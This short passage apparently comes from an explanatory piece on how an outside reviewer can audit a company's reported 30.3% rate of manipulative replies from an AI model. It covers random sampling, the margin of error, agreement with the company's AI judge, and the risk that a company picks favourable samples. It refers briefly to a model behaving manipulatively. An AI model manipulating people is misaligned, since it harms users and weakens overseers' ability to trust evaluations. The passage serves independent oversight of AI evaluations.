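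The reviewer could check the reported rate of 30.3% without reading every reply. A random sample of 400 would estimate it to within about 4.5 percentage points, if the replies came from many different conversations. The reviewer should draw the sample, because a company that picked the replies could leave out the worst ones without changing any published number. The reviewer could then publish the rate they found, how often they disagreed with the company's AI judge, and whether the evidence they can't quote made the model look more or less manipulative than the public version does.
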